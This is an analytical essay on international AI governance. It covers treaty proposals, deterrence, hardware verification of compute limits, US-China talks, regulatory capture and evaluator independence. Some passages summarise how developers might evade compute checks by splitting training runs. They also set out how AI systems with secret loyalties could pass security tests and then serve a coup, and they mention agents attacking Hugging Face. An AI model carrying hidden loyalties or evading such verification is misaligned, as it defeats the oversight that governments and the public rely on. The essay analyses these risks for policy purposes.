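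| AI Safety Project | Give leading researchers the computing power and models to study safety together | The physics laboratory CERN and the fusion project ITER | It may draw scarce experts away from developers, who may refuse access to their models |

Governments have already set up something like the commission. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, does similar work. Speed is a problem for this model, because a full IPCC assessment takes five to seven years, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

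The governance organisation would have to persuade countries to join. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, does this by publicly listing countries with weak controls, so that banks elsewhere treat them with suspicion. An AI body could certify each country's regulator, and members could refuse to sell chips to countries that failed. This could work well against a small state that wanted to host reckless developers, but it would put little pressure on the United States, which designs most of the chips, or China, which is building its own.

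Access matters to countries that will never train a frontier model, and it gives them a reason to accept rules that others wrote. But the collaborative would need to choose carefully what it shared. It could share a model that reads X-rays in a rural clinic with little risk, but sharing the weights of a model that finds flaws in banking software would be more dangerous. The safety project avoids part of this problem because it would share research rather than products. If it grew into a single laboratory that built the world's most advanced models, it would create a different danger by concentrating power.

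### A treaty to stop superintelligence

None of these bodies would necessarily stop anyone from building superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft agreement intended to do so in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt the development of more dangerous AI and let people keep using existing applications. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a monitored facility.

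An H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. Sixteen of them would take about 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴. People could own small clusters with little danger that they would secretly break the limit.

The compute limit in MIRI's draft is a hundredth of California's threshold and a tenth of the EU's, so it would ban new models of a size that developers have been training for years. MIRI sets it low because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. For the same reason, the draft bans research that would make small training runs more powerful. Without that ban, the limit would have to fall every few years. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft. Inspectors can count chips in a warehouse, but to enforce a ban on research, governments would have to monitor what scientists study and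 discuss, including at universities.

MIRI thinks its draft agreement would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when it was written, but concedes that they lacked the political will. The draft allows members to act against a state that pursues superintelligence outside the agreement, so the coalition would need to be strong enough to do that without starting a war.

### Deterrence without a treaty

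*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states may restrain one another even without a signed agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They reason that if a state is close to building superintelligence, it may succeed and dominate everyone else, or lose control of the system and harm everyone. Its rivals therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, by corrupting a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme, by bombing a data centre. Since each side expects this, neither gains from a sudden dash for superintelligence.

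Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They want states to make the threat more stable by explaining what would provoke sabotage and by building large data centres far from cities. They also propose measures to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on detection. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, but no visible event shows when an AI project has become intolerable. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, could give only a wide range for how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would probably know less, so it could strike too late or attack a harmless project. Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly if the developer has copied the weights elsewhere.

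Deterrence is aimed at a state that wants to pull ahead. It does much less to prevent two states from advancing side by side until one loses control of its AI. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA.

### How one country could check another

Both a treaty and stable deterrence need reliable information about the other side's projects. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide. Frontier training is easier to find because it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 proposed hardware methods on a scale from deployable today to speculative. A full check of a training limit might combine some of them in this order:

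1. **Count the chips.** Fewer than two dozen factories could make reasonably advanced chips as of 2023. Each chip would get an identity number, and a registry would follow it from the factory to its destruction.
2. **Locate them.** A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, a signal at the speed of light could have travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.
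3. **Look for undeclared data centres.** Electricity records, customs data and infrared images of waste heat can show where to send inspectors.
4. **Check what the chips computed.** Inspectors need evidence that a declared data centre did not secretly train a model above the limit.

The fourth step is the hardest. A data centre with 20,000 H100 chips, drawing roughly 28 megawatts with its cooling, would need about 145 days to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, which gives inspectors several chances to notice. But it would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about 35 hours. Monthly visits would be too infrequent to catch that reliably, so a strict limit requires a continuous record of what the chips do.

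One way to get such a record is to count operations on the chip itself. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and the chip's owner may be able to alter their readings. Another proposal would put 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, with up to 40,000 transistors per block. Together they would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that such small blocks leave enough room for protection against physical attacks.

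A developer could save snapshots of the model during training. Inspectors would pick some of the intervals between snapshots at random, repeat the calculations on a cluster both sides trust and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing at least one. Researchers have not yet worked out an efficient and provably secure version, and a snapshot check can't reveal a run that the developer never declared.

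| What needs checking | Available now or soon | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number and location of chips | Customs data, a registry, timing checks in software | Location hardware that strongly resists tampering |
| Data centres | Power monitoring and physical inspection | A reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing by power use alone |
| Training runs | Cloud companies' records, software that recognises training on cooperative customers' machines | Secure counters on chips, proof of training, secure processing across many chips |
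| Enforcement | Export controls, loss of access to cloud computing | Dependable off-switches in chips, joint approval of training runs by several governments |

Automatic classifiers are available but not sufficient. In one test, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose it examines 1,000 large computing jobs, of which 10 are secret training runs, and has the same error rate on both kinds of job. It would catch nine or ten of the secret runs but also flag about 50 innocent jobs, leaving inspectors with about 60 alarms to investigate. A developer that tried to disguise its work would make the software less accurate.

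Cheats could also split a large training run into pieces. Ansari cites a calculation that developers could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents. It's unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier models, but as they improve, a large, visible data centre becomes less necessary.

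The most important missing tools will take years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure counters, and another 4 years to get enough chips with the counters into use. If work began in January 2027, the counters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034, years after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Chip-making may also spread to more countries by then, which would make a registry harder to enforce.

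Chips don't need perfect protection against tampering. A government with a good laboratory could open and alter one chip, but altering thousands would be extremely expensive. Ansari therefore recommends the standard used in nuclear inspection, which is that tampering must leave evidence inspectors can find later. A hidden flaw that a government planted at the design stage would be more serious, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

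Off-switches raise a political problem that engineering can't solve, because few governments would want their hospitals and armies to depend on chips that a foreign power could disable. Some proposals would require a majority of participating governments to agree before a chip shuts down or a training run starts, but nobody has built such a system. International nuclear inspectors work with the consent of the states they inspect and have no power to switch off a reactor.

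### Export controls pull in another direction

Only a few companies make advanced chips, and the United States already uses this to keep the chips from China. It has restricted sales since October 2022, and its controls also cover the machines that make the chips. Ansari cites a judgement that the controls have mostly succeeded despite some smuggling. However, Ansari also cites a mathematical model in which very strict controls backfire because they push the rival to develop its own chips faster.

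Recent events fit both findings. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power. In the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China was buying few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". If China catches up, a registry that covers only factories in the United States and allied countries will miss a growing share of the world's chips.

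The United States has also organised its partners. In mid-November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine other countries, including Britain, Japan, India and the United Arab Emirates, according to VOA (2026). They agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed closed and exclusive groups in AI.

Export controls can allow more time for safety work, and chips that report their location would make smuggling easier to catch. But for a treaty to work, China would have to accept similar technology, applied equally to both countries. China would be harder to persuade if the technology had first been introduced to deny it computing power.

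### The attempt to control the atomic bomb

In 1946 governments faced a similar problem with nuclear technology, which also had both civilian and military uses. The United States was then the only country with atomic bombs. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, led a committee on international control. Its expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal and including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal Report in about two months.

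The advisers thought that inspection alone would fail. The same plants could make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors would have to judge each government's intentions while working among engineers who knew the plants better than they did. The report proposed an international authority that would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Countries could do only safer work, such as research with small reactors. A government that built its own enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that no state could gain a monopoly by seizing those on its soil.

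Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added that violators should face swift punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed instead that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons and then settle the controls, and it insisted on keeping its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

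The dispute over whether inspection or disarmament should come first had no easy solution. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to inspection and given up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have disarmed before it could check whether anyone was cheating.

In Dafoe's account, the report needed the technical brilliance of Oppenheimer and the engineer Vannevar Bush. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, almost scuttled it, and Baruch then distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that experts should be ready to adapt their knowledge to whatever negotiation arises, and should have the trust of the negotiators. He also credits H. G. Wells, who described atomic bombs in 1913, with helping the physicist Leo Szilard see years in advance that the world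 would need some form of control.

The case only partly supports Dafoe's argument about preparation. A few well-placed experts produced a serious plan quickly, but better advocacy probably would not have saved it. Stalin was already building a bomb with the help of spies, and the two governments disagreed about much else, including Eastern Europe.

For AI, the report's most useful idea is to ban an activity that inspectors can recognise without judging anyone's motives. A limit on the size of training runs would fit this idea, as long as someone can measure them. The report's approach to owning dangerous plants is harder to apply to AI, because a thief can carry a model's weights away on a few disks but can't carry away a uranium plant. AI also raises the same problem of who moves first. In September 2026 Trump said the United States led China by at least a year and that he was "not looking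 to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### An incident channel that was not yet working

The American and Chinese governments have started with the easier kind of agreement. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. The system is meant to flag incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, 2026). The talks left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

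Both governments announced the channel after Xi's visit to Washington later that week. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two official texts, which are almost the same. Both promise a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but the White House calls the regular talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council calls them the "AI Dialogue". InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the White House gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share.

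In mid-November the channel was still not operating. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two sides relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that they had set the next round of talks for 27 November.

A working channel for warnings would need a list of events that require a warning, a deadline, and an office on each side that is staffed day and night. It would also depend on domestic reporting rules. American officials could not have warned anyone about the agents that attacked Hugging Face until OpenAI knew the agents were its own. If a developer may wait 15 days before it reports an incident to its own government, that government will often not know about the incident in time to warn Beijing quickly.

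### Shenzhen and "globalist regulation"

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. VOA found no such agreement in any written statement after the talks. Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's version mentions no specific limits on military systems.

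In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi reached a narrower agreement that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more but leaves the important terms undefined, so a commander might approve each strike or only a whole campaign, and might have an hour to decide or a few seconds. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

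Trump told the same summit that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). Afterwards he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The two statements are compatible if Trump accepts a deal between two governments but rejects an international body with power over American companies. That position would allow warnings and shared test methods, but not MIRI's treaty or a strong version of Ho's governance organisation.

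### What China says it wants

In its official documents, China favours governing AI through the UN and emphasises access to the technology. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, opposes exclusive groups and supports discussion of an international institution within the UN. In July 2025 China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. These positions suit a country that wants other states' support against American export controls. They may still be sincere, but supporting an institution in principle commits China to much less than letting foreign inspectors into its data centres would.

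The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives a more detailed picture of Chinese expert opinion. Zeng Yi, who works at a Beijing AI safety institute, led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and contributors included people from Alibaba Cloud, Huawei and Tencent. The report states that it represents no country's position. It assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It recommends joint work on safety tests, verification of safety commitments, incident response, AI agents and open models, as well as help for countries with less capacity.

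American and Chinese experts could cooperate on much of this list, but two differences would complicate a treaty. The Chinese-led report treats crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing dangers, and says that what could trigger an existential catastrophe is not yet well understood. It also defines frontier AI by what a system can do, with no fixed threshold for training compute, whereas most verification proposals depend on counting compute. The report leaves out military uses, where distrust between the two countries is likely to be greatest.

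### The UN and the G20

Many other governments want more. In the week of 21 September 2026, the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Aguirre's *Statement* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) also describes a Security Council meeting at which Altman, Amodei and Hugging Face head Clément Delangue asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. According to UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026), neither the United States nor China joined a proposal by world leaders that week to establish control over AI.

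The 22 countries can still coordinate the rules for selling AI in their own markets, which would affect American developers even if the United States didn't sign, but they can't limit a training run in Texas or Shanghai. The Security Council could in principle impose duties on every state, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, as the Soviet Union could in 1946.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Britain plans to seek a compact on AI there. G20 declarations are not legally binding, but the group decides by consensus, so a compact would need the approval of both Trump, the summit's host, and Xi. They could agree on a common definition of a serious incident, and a deadline for warning the countries affected, without having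 to slow AI development or admit inspectors.

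## Could the governing institutions do harm themselves?

A body strong enough to stop a dangerous AI model could also stop a harmless one, protect large companies from new rivals, or help a president control the most capable systems. Opponents of AI regulation often raise these dangers, and many people who want strict rules worry about them too.

### How companies gain from rules

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 account, established firms welcome a costly rule if it hurts newcomers more. Suppose safety audits cost every developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on audits, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half. If the audits drive out a start-up that would have taken $200 million a year in profit from the large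 company, the large company is $180 million a year better off after paying for its own audits.

American airlines enjoyed this kind of protection for decades. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes each airline could fly and what it could charge. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) points out that in 40 years the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline). Congress began removing these controls in 1978, and average fares fell, adjusted for inflation. The FAA, a separate agency, kept its safety rules, and flying continued to get safer. This is good evidence against letting an AI regulator decide how many companies may compete, but much weaker evidence against safety tests.

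Companies can also capture a regulator to keep rules weak. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, say capture occurs only when a policy harms the public interest and industry influence caused it, so a company that persuades officials to adopt a good rule has not captured them. In early 2024 the researchers interviewed 17 policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed its effect on competition.

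One of those three thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs billions of dollars. In the example above, the audit would add at most 2 per cent to that cost. Another said AI companies were not yet seeking protection from competitors because they had not turned their models into successful businesses. That reason is out of date now that investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion.

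Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials consider and which solutions seem normal, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Lobbying came up in 13, the funding of academics in 10, and the withholding of information in 9. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how technology companies promote their own internal practices as the standard, knowing that rivals with fewer resources or different designs will struggle to comply. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, as Anthropic was already doing. A rule based on a company's own practice can still be a good one, so its origin does not prove capture.

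Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that industry hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023. Two interviewees mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption in the EU AI Act that would have helped it. But most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. There was little American AI regulation to capture at the time, and several interviewees expected more officials to move into industry once there was more.

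In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news coverage instead of interviews. They sorted tactics into 27 patterns and found 249 instances in 100 articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. The most common were claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and breaking existing laws or interpreting them in disputed ways. The count measures what journalists reported, and many of the instances may not have changed any policy. But both studies suggest that industry pushes for weaker rules more often than for burdensome ones.

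### The charge against Anthropic and OpenAI

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). The dispute was partly about SB 53. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*, Amodei replied that the bill would affect only companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

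The exemption answers the complaint about start-ups, as long as later laws keep it. Hot Air, a conservative website, objects that Anthropic's draft federal bill sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁵ operations, which Hot Air says is about 1 per cent of what today's leading models use. A low threshold does little harm to small developers if the law also has a test of company size, as Anthropic's June framework does. Audits would still be a heavier burden for a medium-sized challenger than for a large company, because a company with $600 million in revenue might pay as much for an audit as one with $60 billion.

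In posts from August 2026, summarised by the news site Arab48, Amodei called the usual story about capture too simple. He argued that AI already concentrates power in companies with enough chips, and that open models only partly correct this because running the most advanced ones takes a large data centre. In his view, good rules could restrain the leading companies and leave room for smaller ones. He is right that chips are the larger barrier, but a badly designed rule could add another.

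Other critics think AI companies want too little regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, warn of a weak federal law, written to suit industry, that would override stronger state laws. They compare this with the regulation of facial recognition. When campaigners called for bans on police use in 2019, several companies began to support regulation instead, and Washington State eventually passed a Microsoft-backed law that made audits optional.

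The companies' own proposals partly support these critics. OpenAI's June framework would leave the final decision on release to the developer. Anthropic's October draft would override some state rules and let the government block a model only in extreme cases. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the high risk threshold came from California law and that the company would revise the wording on state powers. He added that the draft would let a court halt a dangerous model's internal use. Mowshowitz, who prints the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the power over internal use a big improvement but considers the draft weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act.

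A rule can benefit both its author and the public, so guessing at motives will not settle whether a proposal is good. It is more useful to ask whom the rule would slow down and whether it is stronger than the law that would otherwise pass. Amodei's waiting period would delay Anthropic's own research, but it would also hold back American rivals trying to catch up. The October draft looks worse on the second question, because a stronger bill was already before Congress.

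Those who warn of regulatory capture can have interests too. A forum post titled *reverse regulatory capture* uses that name for cases in which an industry complains about capture to avoid regulation. According to Mowshowitz, Meta put $65 million into its AI campaign for the 2026 midterm elections and later withdrew $25 million of it. He describes the campaign as opposed to regulation.

### Ties between companies and evaluators

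Evaluators can also become too close to the companies they check. METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees, but it relies on the companies for access and computing credits. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that some METR staff used to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. METR has disclosed that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that an accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

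None of this shows that METR has softened a finding, and it has publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence. Few people outside the companies know how to test frontier models, so some overlap is hard to avoid.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Anthropic nevertheless pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

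Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the concern to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that published conditions for embedded evaluation in November. He finds that many of these organisations share people and a philanthropic network. He also observes that embedded evaluation borrows from nuclear safety, where resident inspectors work at the plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission employs those inspectors and recovers most of its budget through fees on the industry. A plant therefore helps to pay for its inspection but, unlike an AI company, can't choose the inspector or end the contract.

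### Too much power in a few hands

Strict licensing could leave only a few companies allowed to build the strongest AI systems, and a single state project would leave only one developer. Either could make AI safer in some ways. Fewer teams usually means less risk-taking in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, and one guarded site is easier to protect from theft than ten. But whoever controlled the state project would also control an extraordinary source of power.

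In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that if AI systems replaced the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs today, a small group or even one person could seize power, including in an established democracy.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a coup needs ten officers, each of whom has a 20 per cent chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Now suppose ten copies of one AI model replace the officers, and the model also has a 20 per cent chance of refusing. The copies will probably all make the same decision, so the chance of a refusal falls to 20 per cent.

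Davidson and colleagues identify three ways AI could make a coup easier:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of government replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI project secretly trains systems to serve him or her. Military robots might pass every security test and then turn on the government that bought them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few officials or executives keep the best systems for themselves and use their abilities in strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power step by step.

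They propose safeguards against these routes. They say developers should set and enforce rules against using AI for a coup, audit models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. In the example, using a second supplier's model would restore some of the independence that the ten human officers provided.

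A licensing agency could become a tool for someone who wants power. When Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, it lost only a contract, but an administration that controlled Anthropic's licence to train models could have threatened the company's whole business. The Commerce Department's June order against two Claude models shows how much pressure officials can already apply without published standards.

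The coup scenario depends on AI systems that can replace most of an army or a civil service, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect soon. Some safeguards also conflict with others. Wider access makes it harder for one group to monopolise a dangerous ability, but it gives more people a chance to misuse or steal it. Avoiding regulation would not remove the danger, because a company's leaders could build secret loyalties into a model without anyone's permission. Audits for such loyalties are therefore useful whether there is one frontier project or many.

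### Surveillance and limits on research

Officials can't enforce a limit on training without knowing who is training what. At first this means watching a few enormous data centres, but enforcing a strict limit could become much more intrusive over time. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁴ in about four and a half years. Today's training run would occupy 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for about nine and a half months, while the later one would need only 100 chips for the same period. To keep that ability out of everyone's hands, inspectors would have to extend their checks to universities and ordinary businesses.

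They might also need to see what the chips are doing. A cloud company that looks closely enough to identify a secret training run may see a hospital's patient data or a firm's unreleased designs.

Surveillance powers have expanded before. The PATRIOT Act let American investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism case, and the National Security Agency used this power to collect the phone records of a large share of the population. The public learned of this only in 2013, from Edward Snowden's leaks. The next year, a federal oversight board reported that it knew of no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

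Controls on research would be harder to keep narrow than controls on chips. Under the research ban in MIRI's draft treaty, officials would have to decide which papers the ban covers. A method that helps people understand a model's errors might also make the model cheaper to train. A broad ban would hurt safety researchers outside the large companies most, because they often have the least computing power and rely on published methods.

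The United States has tried to restrict knowledge before. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. In 1979 the government won a court order that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. In the 1990s the government also used export rules against people who wanted to publish encryption software. It eventually relaxed those rules, partly because of court rulings and pressure from business.

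Supporters of compute limits reply that banks already identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and that a rule for the largest data centres would affect far fewer people. This is a good defence of a high threshold, but it is less convincing for a limit low enough to stop superintelligence permanently, which would have to cover ever smaller computers or restrict research. Someone who considers extinction likely may accept these restrictions, but lawmakers should state them openly in the law.

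### Lost and delayed benefits

In August 2026 Sacks called the plan for an industry-funded AI regulator a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences. He predicted that finished models would wait for tests while China moved ahead. Delaying a model or rushing it out can cause deaths as well as financial losses. The next two examples illustrate this with invented numbers.

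A safety review can lose more lives than it saves. For example, a new model might help emergency dispatchers recognise strokes and save 12,000 lives a year. A regulator takes 12 months to approve it and finds a fault that would have killed 1,000 people. The review saves those 1,000, but 12,000 others die during the delay, a net loss of 11,000 lives. If dispatch centres need eight months to install the system anyway, and can do so during the review, the review adds only four months and the net loss is 3,000.

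Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, and criminals use it to shut down 400 hospitals. An average of 10 additional people die at each, or 4,000 in all. Waiting 60 days to release the model would have given the hospitals time to repair the flaws. The model's medical uses save 6,000 lives a year, so the delay would have led to about 1,000 deaths. Releasing the model immediately therefore results in about 3,000 more deaths than waiting.

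The second wait is worthwhile because it is short and hospitals use it to protect themselves. In the first example, the length of the review causes most of the harm, so adding staff at the regulator could save more lives than weakening standards.

Drug regulation has both prevented harm and caused it by delaying useful drugs. Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that injured more than 10,000 babies, most of them in other countries. In the 1970s, however, the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that the heart drug practolol, already on sale in Britain, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. Doctors then discovered that practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use. Similar drugs turned out to be safer and saved lives, so the delay in approving this type of drug was harmful, even though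 the FDA had reason to be cautious about practolol.

Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has agreed to target dates for its decisions. Typical review times fell from roughly two years to about one. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. An AI law that automatically allows a model's release when the regulator runs out of time would put similar pressure on reviewers.

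Governments could also make up some of the lost time elsewhere. Axios notes that Amodei wants agencies such as the FDA to approve drugs discovered with AI faster. If that cut a year from a process that now takes seven or eight, patients would gain more than they lost from waiting a few months between models.

### Which safeguards have a record?

Legislators have tried to control powerful regulators for a long time, with mixed results:

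| Safeguard | Where governments have used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | American aviation, where the FAA regulates safety but not fares or routes | Flying became cheaper and safer after Congress ended control of fares and routes |
| Separate bodies | American nuclear power since 1975, offshore drilling since 2011 | Promoting the industry and policing it became separate jobs; the effect on accidents is hard to isolate |
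| Published reasons and appeals | Most American agencies since 1946 | Courts can overturn badly explained decisions, but cases may take years |
| Independent choice and payment of auditors | Pollution checks on factories in Gujarat, India | Auditors reported more honestly and factories polluted less |
| Exemptions for small firms | French employment law | Small firms save money, but many stop growing just below the threshold |
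| Legislative oversight | Intelligence agencies, aviation after the 737 MAX crashes | Investigators exposed serious failures, mostly after the harm |

The Gujarat result is the strongest evidence in the table because it comes from a randomised experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. Anthropic lists random assignment and a common fund as options in its June framework. This design addresses the conflict that Accenture's contract creates, although rechecking would be harder for AI because a model's hidden aims are harder to measure than smoke.

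A narrow mandate would also protect an AI regulator from pressure by groups outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a regulator can be captured without corruption, and that a central regulator would face demands from established professions. Lawyers or radiologists, for example, might ask it to keep AI out of their work on safety grounds. An agency with authority only over catastrophic risks would have a clear reason to refuse.

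One way to separate testing from approval is to let private bodies do the testing. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which companies would have to hire. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. Competition might produce better tests than a ministry would, but if companies choose their regulator, the government must check the results and withdraw licences from regulators that are too lenient. A separate public official, who doesn't depend on companies for contracts, could then decide whether to block a model.

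Appeals raise the question of whether officials can halt a model before a court rules. Cimino compares Anthropic's plan for court orders to the rules on urgent workplace dangers, under which American officials ask a federal judge to intervene. Mowshowitz replies that the comparison fails for irreversible catastrophes, and wants officials to halt the model first and argue in court afterwards. A law could allow this for a limited time. For instance, officials might halt a model for 14 days, publish their grounds, and give any classified details to the judge. The halt would end after 14 days unless a court extended it. If the officials were wrong, the company would lose two weeks of sales.

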